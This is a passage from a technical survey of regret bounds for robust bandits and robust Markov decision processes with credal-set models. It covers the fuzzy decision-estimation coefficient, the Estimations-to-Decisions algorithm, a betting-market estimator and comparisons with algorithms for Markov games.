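The two bounds differ by the factor $\ln|\mathcal H|$, which comes from estimating which model is true. Foster and colleagues call its role a deep issue and leave it open. The factor matters in linear bandits with $D$ features, where the lower bound from the DEC is $\sqrt{DT}$ but the best possible regret is of order $D\sqrt T$. In other cases, the lower bound is all a designer needs. For example, it is of order $2^D$ for reinforcement learning in which the optimal value function is linear in $D$ features.

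The original DEC of 2021 has no cutoff and instead subtracts a charge for information:

$$\text{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal H,\hat M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal H}E_{a\sim p}\Big[\max_{a'}f^M(a')-f^M(a)-\gamma\,\text{Hel}^2(\hat M(a),M(a))\Big].$$

With a larger $\gamma$, the agent accepts more regret for the same information. For $A$ arms, this "offset" DEC is of order $A/\gamma$. Another version applies to agents whose losses during training don't count. Such an agent may use one distribution to gather information and another for its final choice, so its DEC is never larger.

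*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) argues that in interactive problems, unlike in supervised learning, one cannot determine how hard a problem is without also asking how to solve it. The DEC measures the difficulty, and the $p$ that attains the minimum specifies how much the agent should explore.

### Three changes for credal sets

With set-valued models, nature can make a broad model look like a narrow one. Suppose the agent is sure that an arm's mean reward is between 0.8 and 0.9. A model that allows any mean from 0.4 to 0.9 could produce everything the agent expects, so no observation that fits the belief can count against the model. The reverse is not true, since a mean of 0.4 would refute the belief. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-sided distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$:

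$$\text{Hel}(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}\text{Hel}(\mu,\nu).$$

This distance is zero whenever $\Phi$ contains $\Psi$. If rewards are 1 or 0, the squared distance is 0 from the narrow interval to the wide one and about 0.088 in the other direction.

The DEC for set-valued models also measures the agent's loss differently. The classical definition subtracts $f^M(a)$, the reward of the chosen action $a$ under the model $M$. For a set-valued model, this is the worst-case reward, and the actual reward may be much higher. If the true model guarantees only 0.4 for an arm that keeps yielding 0.8, counting its reward as 0.4 would make a good choice look bad. The agent doesn't know the actual reward in advance, so the new definition instead subtracts $f^{\hat M}(a)$, the reward under the current estimate $\hat M$. The regret bound then needs a separate guarantee that the estimate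 doesn't overstate the reward too much.

The last change softens the cutoff. The algorithm that goes with the constrained DEC did not carry over well, mainly because it gave no guarantee for models just beyond the cutoff. The "fuzzy" DEC gives each model a weight $w(M)\ge0$, with a total of at most 1, and applies the limit to the weighted distance:

$$\text{dec}^{f}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\hat M)=\min_p\max_w\Big\{\sum_M w(M)\Big(\max_a f^M(a)-E_{p}[f^{\hat M}(a)]\Big)\ :\ \sum_M w(M)\,E_{p}\big[\text{Hel}^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

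A model whose squared distance is $2\varepsilon^2$ can still have a weight of one half, so half of its loss counts. The fuzzy DEC equals the smallest value of $\max(\text{dec}_\gamma,0)+\gamma\varepsilon^2$ over all $\gamma$, where $\text{dec}_\gamma$ is the offset DEC with the same changes to the distance and the loss. In the classical theory, this expression is only an upper bound on the constrained DEC.

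The two-arm example from the discussion of regret shows how the fuzzy DEC determines the amount of exploration. Arm A has a mean of 0.6, and arm B's mean is at least 0.4 in the wider model and at least 0.8 in the narrower one. Let rewards be 1 or 0, and suppose the current estimate is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The estimate fits the wider model perfectly, and its squared distance from the narrower model at arm B is 0.051. If the agent pulls B with probability $q$, the largest weighted loss is

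$$0.1\,q+0.2\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{0.051\,q}.$$

The first part is the reward lost by pulling an arm that looks worse than A. The second comes from the chance that B is really worth 0.8, where the narrower model gets the largest weight the limit allows. For $\varepsilon=0.0039$, the best $q$ is about 0.024, so the agent should try B in about one round in 40. The DEC is then about 0.005.

Allowing the estimate $\hat M$ to assign credal sets never makes the problem harder. Replacing each set with its worst distribution leaves the forecast rewards unchanged and can only shrink the distances to the models, so the DEC can only grow. An upper bound on the DEC for all single-distribution estimates therefore holds for every estimate. The rest of the theory uses ordinary probabilities as forecasts, even though the hypotheses are sets.

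### The Estimations-to-Decisions algorithm

Estimations-to-Decisions (E2D) is a method of Foster and colleagues' from 2021 that turns any procedure for forecasting outcomes into a procedure for choosing actions. In the version by Appel and Kosoy, each round has four steps:

1. The estimator forecasts the distribution of outcomes for every action.
2. The agent finds the $p$ that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC for this forecast and the models it has not yet discarded.
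3. It draws an action from $p$ and observes the outcome.
4. It adds each model's expected squared distance from the forecast to a running total, and discards any model whose total exceeds a limit $\beta$.

The estimator must come with two guarantees, each of which may fail with probability at most $\delta$. The inaccuracy bound $\beta$ limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true model. The optimism bound $\alpha$ limits the total amount by which the forecast rewards exceed the expected rewards that nature actually provides. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, the regret under every model in the class is at most

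$$2T\,\text{dec}^{f}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta.$$

The proof splits each round's loss into the maximin value minus the forecast reward, and the forecast reward minus the actual one. The second part adds up to at most $\alpha$. The bound on the first part depends on the true model's squared distance from the forecast in that round, written as $k\varepsilon^2$. If $k\le1$, the loss is at most the DEC. If $k>1$, the model can still have weight $1/k$, so $1/k$ of the loss is at most the DEC, and the loss is at most $k$ times the DEC. The values of $k$ over all rounds add up to at most $\beta/\varepsilon^2=T$, so each of the two cases contributes at most $T$ times the DEC, which gives the factor of 2. The last term, $2T\delta$, covers the cases in which one of the guarantees fails.

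In the two-arm example with a million rounds and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the estimator described below has $\beta=15.2$, which gives the value of $\varepsilon$ used above. If the forecast for B stays at 0.5, the narrower model's total passes 15.2 after about 12,200 rounds. By then the agent has pulled B about 300 times and, if B's mean is 0.5, lost about 30 in reward. It then discards the narrower model and pulls only A. The theorem's bound is much looser. Its first term alone is more than 9,700, because the bound treats every round as if the agent had not discarded any model.

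### Accurate forecasts that promise too much

The optimism bound isn't needed in the classical theory, because the forecast rewards are close to the true rewards whenever the forecasts are close to the one true distribution. If the squared distances sum to $\beta$, the errors in the rewards sum to at most $\sqrt{2\beta T}$.

This fails for sets, as Appel and Kosoy show with a single-arm example. Under the true model, the arm's mean reward is at least 0.7, and nature gives a reward of 0.8 every round. A forecast of 0.9 every round always lies in the model's set, so its inaccuracy is zero, but it is 0.1 too high each time, which adds up to 100,000 over a million rounds. An agent that relied on such forecasts could keep choosing this arm when another reliably gave 0.85.

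Forecasting the average of past rewards would solve this example, but it can fail if nature's choices change. Suppose the arm's average reward is 0.9 for the first half million rounds and 0.7 for the rest. The running average then falls only slowly from 0.9 to 0.8, and the excess comes to about 69,000. All these forecasts are also inside the model's set. With such an estimator, $\alpha$ can grow in proportion to $T$, which makes the regret bound useless.

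### A betting market with a pessimist

Appel and Kosoy solve both problems with the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), which works like a prediction market. The idea comes partly from work on defensive forecasting by Shafer, Vovk and Takemura. Each model has a bettor, and these bettors split half of the starting wealth equally. A pessimistic bettor gets almost all of the other half. The tiny remainder goes to a bettor that always backs the uniform distribution, which ensures that the market never gives any outcome a probability of zero.

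The market's forecast for an action is the distribution $\mu$ that minimizes the wealth-weighted average of these terms:

- $2\,\text{Hel}^2(\mu\to M(a))$ for the bettor of model $M$, and the same expression with the uniform distribution for the uniform bettor;
- $\eta\,E_\mu[r]$ for the pessimist, where $r$ is the reward and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$ is a small stake.

The forecast therefore stays close to the models whose bettors are rich, and where those models leave a choice it leans towards low rewards.

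When the outcome $o$ arrives, the algorithm multiplies the wealth of each model's bettor by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_M(o)}{\hat M(o)}}+\text{Hel}^2(\hat M\to M),$$

where $\hat M$ is the forecast for the chosen action and $\mu_M$ is the distribution nearest to it in the model's set. Suppose the forecast gives success a chance of 0.5, and the model requires at least 0.7. The nearest distribution gives success exactly 0.7, and the squared distance is 0.021. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by

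$$\sqrt{0.7/0.5}+0.021=1.204\ \text{ on success},\qquad \sqrt{0.3/0.5}+0.021=0.796\ \text{ on failure}.$$

At the market's odds the average is $0.5\cdot1.204+0.5\cdot0.796=1$, so the bet is fair. If the true chance of success is 0.7, the average is 1.082, and over many bets the bettor's wealth would double about every 11 rounds. If the chance is 0.9, which the model also allows, wealth would grow faster. The bettor therefore profits from a bad forecast whichever distribution in the true model's set governs the outcome.

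The choice of forecast also keeps the total wealth constant after every outcome. For example, if the only other bettor has the same wealth and represents a model in which the chance of success is at most 0.3, the best compromise between the two models is 0.5. A success then multiplies one bettor's wealth by 1.204 and the other's by 0.796, and a failure does the reverse, so the total stays the same.

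This limits the inaccuracy. The bettor for a true model starts with a share of $1/(2|\mathcal H|)$ and can never own more than everything, so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most $2|\mathcal H|$. If the forecasts were often far from the model, its profits would exceed that limit. The proof makes this precise and gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a total squared distance of at most

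$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

For 1,000 models and $\delta=10^{-6}$ this is about 21, however long the agent runs. It is close to the bound for Bayesian updating with ordinary models.

The pessimistic bettor limits the optimism. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 plus $\eta$ times the difference between the forecast reward and the reward that arrives. If the forecast stayed at 0.9 while the arm paid 0.8, the pessimist would gain about $0.1\eta$ per round. For a million rounds $\eta$ is about 0.0008, so the pessimist would own the whole market after about 8,300 rounds. This cannot happen, so the forecasts cannot remain too high. In fact, if the bettor for "at least 0.7" owns the other half, the market starts with a forecast just below 0.7. A forecast that is too low does no harm to $\alpha$, which counts only the net excess of the forecasts over the actual rewards. The bound is

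$$\alpha=\sqrt T\Big(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

With $\delta=10^{-6}$ and a million rounds this is about 6,900, compared with the excess of 100,000 in the example.

### Infinite classes

The bound on inaccuracy is infinite if the class has infinitely many models. The usual remedy is to choose finitely many models so that every model in the class is close to one of them. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of models that suffices when "close" means within a Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon$ for every action. The distance is two-sided, so each distribution in either model's set must have a close counterpart in the other's.

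With ordinary models, the representative nearest to the truth is usually slightly wrong, and the proof has to keep track of the error. Set-valued models avoid this difficulty. Appel and Kosoy enlarge each representative's sets to include all distributions within $\varepsilon$ of them. If a model in the class is true, the enlarged version of its representative is exactly true as well. They run RUE on the enlarged models and obtain

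$$\beta\le2\ln\frac{2N(\varepsilon)}{\delta}+8T\varepsilon^2,$$

with the same $\alpha$ as before.

For a class with $D$ free parameters, $N(\varepsilon)$ typically grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^D$. Choosing $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$ makes $\beta$ of order $D\ln T$. With $D=10$, a million rounds and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the bound is about 175, so going from 1,000 models to this infinite class multiplies it by only about 8.

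### When is a class power-law learnable?

A class is power-law learnable if its fuzzy DEC, for the worst estimate, is at most of order $\varepsilon^p$ for some $p>0$, and some estimator has inaccuracy and optimism bounds that each grow more slowly than $T$ by at least some fixed power. Under these conditions, E2D has regret of order $T^c$ for some $c<1$. If $\beta$ grows only logarithmically and $p\le1$, the exponent is $1-p/2$, ignoring logarithms.

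In the other direction, if the DEC eventually exceeds every multiple of $\varepsilon^p$ for every $p>0$, no algorithm can keep its regret to order $T^c$ for any $c<1$. So for classes on which estimation is feasible, what matters is whether the DEC shrinks like a power of $\varepsilon$. (A DEC that kept alternating between fast and slow decay would fit neither statement.)

The class of inequalities used earlier to show that the sine parameter matters makes a good test. Each hypothesis there requires only that the mean reward of arm $x$ be at least $z\cdot x$, with $x$ and $z$ on the unit sphere in $D$ dimensions. An estimate that every arm pays $1-\delta'$ on average conflicts with a hypothesis $z$ only in a small cap of arms around $z$. Whatever $p$ the agent uses, some cap has a probability of order at most $\delta'^{(D-1)/2}$, and within it the squared distance is of order at most $\delta'$.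 The agent loses $\delta'$ per round under that hypothesis, so the DEC is at least of order

$$\varepsilon^{4/(D+1)}.$$

The exponent is 0.18 for $D=21$ and goes to zero as $D$ grows. An infinite-dimensional sphere has infinitely many caps that don't overlap, so some cap has a probability as close to zero as we like. The DEC then stays above 0.29 for every $\varepsilon$, and the class isn't power-law learnable.

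The condition on estimation can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose each of 1,000 actions also lights a lamp, which is always red or always green for that action. The pattern of colors is unknown and doesn't affect rewards. A class of ordinary models must include every pattern, which multiplies its size by $2^{1000}$ and adds 693 to RUE's bound on inaccuracy. Set-valued models can leave the colors unspecified, which removes the added 693. A designer can therefore make estimation easier by leaving unspecified whatever the agent doesn't need to predict.

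### The gap between the bounds

The lower bound for set-valued models is weaker than the classical one. If the DEC is of order $\varepsilon^p$, the two regret bounds have the following exponents of $T$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the estimation term.

| DEC | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | 5/6 | 3/4 |
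| $\varepsilon^{1/10}$ | 0.95 | 0.944 |

When the DEC is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, regret over a million rounds could be roughly 32,000 or 1,000, and the theory doesn't determine which is closer to the truth. The gap between the bounds closes as the exponent $p$ goes to zero, so the bounds can identify the classes that no algorithm can learn at a power-law rate, even though they often leave the rate uncertain.

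The difference comes from the proof of the lower bound, which compares an agent facing the worst estimate with the same agent facing a true model in which nature chooses outcomes as close to that estimate as it can. Small differences in outcomes accumulate over $T$ rounds, so the agent's behaviour in the two cases can differ by about $\varepsilon\sqrt T$. The proof works only if this is smaller than the DEC, which is the loss it is meant to establish. When the DEC is $\sqrt\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ must be below $1/T$, whereas the upper bound uses an $\varepsilon$ of about $1/\sqrt T$. Nobody has shown whether a better proof or a better algorithm would close the gap.

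The sphere example suggests that the lower bound is close to tight when $p$ is small. For $D=21$ the bound gives an exponent of 0.889, and counting caps directly gave 0.9. E2D's guarantee for this class cannot have an exponent below 0.909.

### A better bound for linear constraints

For the robust linear bandits that IUCB was designed to solve, Appel and Kosoy bound the fuzzy DEC by

$$16\Big(\frac1{\text{sine}}+1\Big)R\sqrt{mD}\;\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon,$$

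where $D$ is the number of unknown parameters and $m$ the number of equations. They assume finite sets of actions and outcomes, but the sizes of these sets don't appear in the bound.

By the minimax theorem, the proof can let nature choose its mixture of models before the agent replies. The agent draws a model from the same mixture and plays that model's best action, much as in Thompson sampling. It loses reward only if the forecast is wrong about the action it plays. With $D$ parameters, the equations can be wrong in at most $D$ independent directions. So if the forecast is often wrong about a model's own best action, it must also be wrong fairly often about the best actions of other models in the mixture, and playing those actions then provides information.

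Estimation in this class costs an inaccuracy of order $D\ln T$, so E2D uses an $\varepsilon$ of about $\sqrt{D/T}$. The DEC contributes one factor of $\sqrt D$ and the estimator another, which gives a regret of order

$$D\Big(\frac1{\text{sine}}+1\Big)R\sqrt{mT},$$

ignoring logarithms. The factor $D$, which replaces the $D^2$ in IUCB's bound, is the same as in the best bound for ordinary linear bandits.

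For the doctor with ten unknown parameters, the same values as before give a bound of about $540\sqrt T$ for E2D, compared with $4{,}600\sqrt T$ for IUCB. The E2D bound falls below $T$ after about 290,000 rounds, compared with 21 million for IUCB. At one prescription a month, 290,000 rounds would still take 24,000 years, even without the constant of 16 and the logarithms. E2D must solve an optimisation over all actions and models in every round, and Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation this takes. They apply the same method to robust MDPs, with a different measure of inaccuracy.

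### When nature switches between ordinary models

In *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022) use ordinary models but let nature choose a different one from the class in every round, and they measure hindsight regret. E2D no longer works, because there is no fixed model to estimate. Instead, they use a generalisation of Exp3 that searches in each round for a reward estimator suited to the class. They also modify it to keep regret low with high probability, since plain Exp3 can have regret proportional to $T$ in a constant fraction of runs.

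The regret now depends on the DEC of the convex hull of the class, which contains every mixture of its models. The models compared with the estimate can now be mixtures too, whereas the 2023 result allowed only the estimate to be one. If the number of decisions is finite, hindsight regret below order $T$ is possible exactly when this larger DEC falls like a power of $1/\gamma$. The lower bound requires some conditions on the algorithm's chance of doing very badly.

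Adversarial rewards make little difference to some bandits because their classes of reward functions already equal their convex hulls, so taking the hull doesn't change the DEC. For example, a mixture of linear reward functions is linear, and a mixture of arbitrary mean rewards for $A$ arms is another list of mean rewards.

A mixture of MDPs, however, is usually not an MDP. Suppose a robot passes two junctions. In one MDP it earns 1 at each, and in another it earns nothing at either. If a coin toss selects the MDP, the reward at the second junction always equals the reward at the first. The robot's state at the second junction is the same in both cases, so the future depends on more than the current state. Allowing such mixtures makes the DEC of finite MDPs exponentially larger, which agrees with the lower bound from the combination lock.

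Set-valued models can describe the same freedom without this drawback. A single model can include all the MDPs that nature may use, with a credal set for each policy that contains every mixture of the resulting outcomes. The fuzzy DEC of a class that contains only this model is at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, however many MDPs there are, because the agent can play the model's maximin policy. That policy may still do worse than the best one in hindsight.

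## What regret is achievable in episodic problems with states?

An agent that doesn't know which set-valued model is true usually has to learn this while nature is already choosing from that model's sets, and its losses while learning count as regret. An agent that trains at the centre of an uncertainty set, by contrast, faces nature's choices only after training.

### An episode as one round

Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round of a robust bandit. The arm is a policy, which gives a distribution over actions for every step and state. The outcome is the trajectory, which is the list of states, actions and rewards in the episode.

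Let $M(h,s,a)$ be the credal set for the reward and next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Nature picks a distribution from this set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, in this episode and in earlier ones. A complete rule $\sigma$ for nature's choices within an episode, together with a policy $\pi$, produces a distribution over trajectories, written $\sigma\bowtie\pi$. The credal set of the arm $\pi$ is

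$$\{\sigma\bowtie\pi\;:\;\sigma\text{ always chooses from the sets of }M\}.$$

Maximin value and maximin regret then keep their earlier definitions, with $T$ counting episodes.

With 10 steps, 10 states at each step and 4 actions, there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$, so running Exp3 over policies is infeasible. But a trajectory gives information about every policy that takes the same actions in the same states, and a good learner has to use this information.

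### Hidden moves

A robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, also called a Markov game, in which two players' actions jointly determine the reward and the next state. Each distribution that nature may choose is one of the opponent's actions. Conversely, a game becomes a robust MDP if the credal set for each state and action contains the distributions produced by all the opponent's actions and their mixtures.

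The agent sees the reward and the next state but not the opponent's action. Suppose it takes the same action in the same state 1,000 times and reaches a good state 500 times. The opponent may have set the probability of reaching the good state to 0.5 every time, or to 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Tian and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn the transition law of such a game even from unlimited data, so it cannot first explore until it knows the law and then exploit that knowledge.

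In a robust MDP, nature sees the agent's current action before responding, whereas most work on games assumes simultaneous moves. In matching pennies, letting nature respond to the action lowers the matching player's guaranteed chance of winning from one half to zero, so every agent has zero maximin regret in the robust version. For this reason, as Liu and colleagues note, Appel and Kosoy's bound doesn't carry over to simultaneous games. Treating each probability distribution over actions at a state as a separate action would restore the guarantee of one half, but there would then be infinitely many actions, and Appel and Kosoy's bound grows with the number of actions.

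Conversely, a regret bound for simultaneous games covers robust MDPs if it doesn't depend on the number of opponent moves. A robust MDP can be written as a simultaneous game in which each move of the hidden opponent is a list of replies, one for each action the agent might take. With 4 actions and 10 possible distributions after each, the opponent has 10,000 moves. This opponent can respond to the current action just as nature can, so the game has the robust MDP's maximin value. However, the bounds below assume that the opponent's strategy within an episode depends only on the step and the state, while Appel and Kosoy allow nature to react to the whole trajectory.

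### Known sets in unknown places

Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied an early version of the problem in 2013. As Appel and Kosoy describe it, the transition distribution for each state-action pair is either fixed or chosen by nature from a set that the agent knows in advance.

For instance, a delivery might arrive on time with some fixed, unknown probability, or nature might choose any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 each day. If 70 per cent of deliveries arrive on time for 500 days and only 30 per cent for the next 500, the agent can conclude that the probability isn't fixed. It then plans for 0.2, which it already knew to be the worst case. If nature instead chooses 0.7 every day, the agent will never discover that nature is choosing, but it loses nothing by relying on 0.7.

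Appel and Kosoy call this a very narrow special case of their framework. The agent has to learn where nature is free to choose, but it never has to learn an unknown set.

### Learning values without a transition law

Tian and colleagues proved the first regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$ when the opponent's moves are hidden and the learner has no prior knowledge of the game. Their algorithm, V-ol, keeps an optimistic value estimate for each state at each step, without estimating transition probabilities. It chooses actions with a separate adversarial bandit algorithm, similar to Exp3, for each state and step. After a visit, the bandit algorithm receives the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state as feedback. The value estimate then moves towards the same sum plus a bonus for uncertainty.

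V-ol gives recent visits more weight. On the $t$-th visit to a state, the new observation has weight $(GH+1)/(GH+t)$, where $H$ is the number of steps and a larger $G$ means a shorter memory. With $S$ states at each step, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}+H^2S,$$

ignoring logarithms. An earlier algorithm by Yu Bai and co-authors, designed for training both players together, corresponds to $G=1$. The second term is then $KH$, which is as large as the total possible reward. Increasing $G$ reduces this term but makes the estimates noisier. The best choice gives regret of order

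$$H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$$

once $K$ is at least $H^3SA$. For $H=S=10$ and $A=4$, this is 40,000 episodes.

An example from the newer of the two 2026 papers by Liu and colleagues shows why old observations are harmful. Suppose a state at the second step has a cost of 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and a cost of 1 for the last 10,000. If the agent estimates this cost with a running average, the estimate only reaches 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the costs fed back to the first step's bandit algorithm total about 50, while the agent's actual costs total 10,000.

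A shorter memory reduces the delay, but the agent must then relearn its choices from fewer observations. If it remembers about $W$ of the $K$ episodes, the delay adds about $W$ to the regret and the relearning adds about $K/\sqrt W$. For a million episodes, these are equal at $W=10{,}000$, where each is 10,000, or $K^{2/3}$. Liu and colleagues prove that a related algorithm, epoch V-learning, has worst-case regret of at least order $K^{2/3}$ with any fixed memory setting, even against an opponent that changes strategy at most once.

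The loss can be smaller if the algorithm adjusts its memory to the opponent. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues restart epoch V-learning when they detect a change and obtain regret of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\},$$

where $C$ measures how much the opponent's strategies vary and $L$ counts how often they change. With 10 changes in a million episodes, $\sqrt{LK}$ is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for $K^{2/3}$. These figures leave out factors that depend on $H$, $S$ and $A$.

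### Replacing each model with one inequality per state

Appel and Kosoy achieve a regret rate of $\sqrt T$ for robust MDPs with the Estimations-to-Decisions algorithm. Estimation is the main obstacle because a credal set can have any number of corners and no finite list of parameters describes all robust MDPs. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each robust MDP with a much simpler model, called a surrogate, and learn that instead.

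The robust Bellman equation suggests how to construct one. Let $v_h(s)$ be the worst-case value of state $s$ at step $h$, and let $a_{h,s}$ be the action that attains it. For this recommended action, the surrogate allows every distribution $\mu$ that satisfies

$$E_\mu\big[r+v_{h+1}(s')\big]\ \ge\ v_h(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The distributions that satisfy such an inequality form a half-space. For all other actions the surrogate allows any distribution.

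Suppose the rest of the episode is worth 0.8 to a shopkeeper with a full shelf and 0.3 to one with an empty shelf. Ordering earns 0.1 today, and the chance of a full shelf tomorrow is between 0.6 and 0.8. Waiting earns 0.2, with a chance between 0.2 and 0.8. The worst cases are

$$\text{order: }0.1+0.6\cdot0.8+0.4\cdot0.3=0.70,$$
$$\text{wait: }0.2+0.2\cdot0.8+0.8\cdot0.3=0.60.$$

In the surrogate, the recommended action is to order, and the only requirement is that the reward plus tomorrow's value be at least 0.70 on average. The surrogate therefore allows a reward of 0.2 with a 0.4 chance of a full shelf, which the original model excludes. It does not constrain the results of waiting.

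The agent loses nothing important through this simplification. Every distribution in the original sets satisfies the inequalities, so if the original model is true, its surrogate is true as well. An agent that follows the recommended actions can add up the inequalities along the episode. The values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

$$E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h\Big]\ \ge\ v_1(s_1).$$

The surrogate therefore guarantees as much as the original model, and low regret on the surrogate implies low regret on the original.

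Appel and Kosoy assume that nature has at least one way of behaving under which the agent's expected reward over the rest of the episode can never exceed 1. This keeps all the worst-case values between 0 and 1. The assumption is weaker than limiting the total reward of every episode to 1, because the agent may still get more than 1 when nature behaves in other ways.

### From surrogates to a regret bound

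For each step and state, a surrogate consists of one action, one number for each possible next state and one lower limit. With $H=S=10$, that is 100 actions and 1,100 numbers. Appel and Kosoy adapt their betting-market estimator to this class. Their inaccuracy bound is of order $HS^2$, ignoring logarithms, which is about how many numbers a surrogate contains. Their optimism bound is of order $H\sqrt T$.

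They also change how the DEC measures the distance between a forecast and a model. The new measure follows the trajectories predicted by the forecast and sums, over the steps of the episode, the squared Hellinger distance from the forecast for the next reward and state to the model's credal set. Before comparing rewards, it replaces each one with a coin toss that has the same mean, so a reward of 0.3 becomes a 0.3 chance of 1.

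With this measure, the fuzzy DEC is at most

$$2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

A rough calculation gives the same order. A bandit with $A$ arms has an offset DEC of about $A/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the value placed on information. If a policy reaches a state with probability $p$, information gathered there counts only $p$ times as much, so the loss in that state is about $A/(\gamma p)$. The agent incurs this loss only with probability $p$, so its expected loss is again about $A/\gamma$. Adding the losses over $HS$ pairs of step and state gives about $HSA/\gamma$, and minimizing $HSA/\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon^2$ over $\gamma$ gives $2\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$.

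In the full proof, the agent adds an exploration bonus to the value of each state, and the bonus is larger for states it rarely reaches. This is circular, because the bonuses determine the best policy, but the policy determines how often the agent reaches each state and therefore the bonuses. Appel and Kosoy prove that there is always a policy that is nearly consistent with the bonuses it produces. The agent can play this one policy for the whole episode, whereas in the corresponding proof for ordinary MDPs it chooses at random among several.

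Putting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{HS^2/T}$ into the DEC bound and multiplying by $T$ gives a regret of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

Comparing this bound with V-ol's requires dividing the rewards in Tian and colleagues' setting by $H$, so that an episode's total is at most 1. V-ol's bound then becomes $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy's bound is lower only when $T>S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for $S=10$ and $A=4$. Neither paper gives this figure, which comes from equating the two formulas without their constants and logarithms. At that point, with 10 steps per episode, both formulas allow an average loss of 0.1 per episode.

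### Why inequalities are easier to learn here

In robust bandits, lower limits on the mean reward were hard to learn in high dimensions because pulling most of the infinitely many arms gave no evidence about a given hypothesis. A surrogate also has many parameters, but each state has only $A$ candidates for the recommended action. The DEC bound therefore depends on $HSA$, regardless of how many numbers the inequalities contain. With one step and one state, each surrogate only guarantees that a particular arm's mean reward is at least some amount, and Exp3 already has low maximin regret for this problem.

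With more steps, the agent benefits from seeing the whole trajectory. If it follows a surrogate's recommended actions and its average reward falls short of $v_1(s_1)$ by 0.1, the violations of the inequalities along its path must add up to at least 0.1 on average. The evidence against the surrogate therefore appears in states the agent visits. If the agent saw only its total reward, it would know that some inequality had failed, but not which one.

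### When the agent can see the opponent's moves

An agent that sees the opponent's actions can learn a game much as it would learn an ordinary MDP, by keeping a separate record for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action. If the opponent has $B$ actions, each step has $SAB$ combinations. Qiaomin Xie and co-authors gave an algorithm of this kind in 2020, with regret of order $\sqrt{H^4S^3A^3B^3K}$ in the tabular case. Tian and colleagues' Q-ol algorithm reduces this to $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$.

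Both rates are of order $\sqrt K$, but their growth with $B$ can be a serious problem. Five opponents with 4 actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so $B$ contributes a factor of 32 to Q-ol's bound and about 33,000 to Xie and co-authors'. V-ol's bound doesn't depend on $B$. By these formulas, Q-ol's bound is lower than V-ol's only after about $H^3SAB^3$ episodes. For $H=S=10$ and $A=4$, this is about 2.6 million episodes against one such opponent and $4\times10^{13}$ against five.

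*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* gives an algorithm with regret of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ against the best policy in hindsight among those that depend only on the step and state. This guarantee is stronger than low regret against the value of the game. It cannot hold in general when the opponent's moves are hidden, because the best policy in the combination lock is of this type and finding it takes exponentially many episodes. The guarantee therefore requires either more information about the opponent or a more limited opponent.

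Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural, for their purposes, to assume that the agent sees nature's moves. In a robust MDP, nature's move is a probability distribution, so the agent would have to see, for example, the chance of rain each day as well as whether it rained.

### A root-K bound for simultaneous moves

Liu and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt K$ on empirical Nash-value regret. It is also the first worst-case bound of that order on regret against the value of a simultaneous game with hidden moves.

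Their learner considers many candidate tables, each of which predicts the loss over the rest of the episode from every state. For each table, it also learns which actions work best if the predictions are right. A table and its actions play a role similar to a surrogate in Appel and Kosoy's proof. After an episode, the learner checks at each visited state whether the immediate loss plus the table's prediction for the next state exceeded its prediction for the current state. If so, the learner reduces the table's weight.

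The learner may also rely on different tables in different states. If it followed the table with the lowest prediction in each state, switching tables on reaching a new state could never raise the prediction for that state, so the predictions would be consistent along the episode whatever the opponent did. But that table may have a tiny weight, which makes the learning updates very noisy. The learner therefore solves an optimisation problem in each episode to balance consistency against noise.

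The regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ counts the states across all steps and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. The formula stays the same if $S$ instead counts the states at each step and an episode's total loss is at most 1, because the two changes cancel. The formula doesn't depend on the number of opponent moves, so it also covers robust MDPs under the conditions given earlier. For robust MDPs, this regret is lower than Appel and Kosoy's bound whenever each step has more states than the episode has steps.

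The table shows all the bounds on this common scale. The last column shows each bound divided by the number of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, for $H=S=10$, $A=B=4$ and 100 million episodes.

| Method | Opponent's moves | Regret bound | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and co-authors | visible | $H\sqrt{S^3A^3B^3K}$ | 2.0 (no guarantee) |
| Q-ol | visible | $\sqrt{H^3SABK}$ | 0.040 |
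| V-ol | hidden | $H(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | 0.074 |
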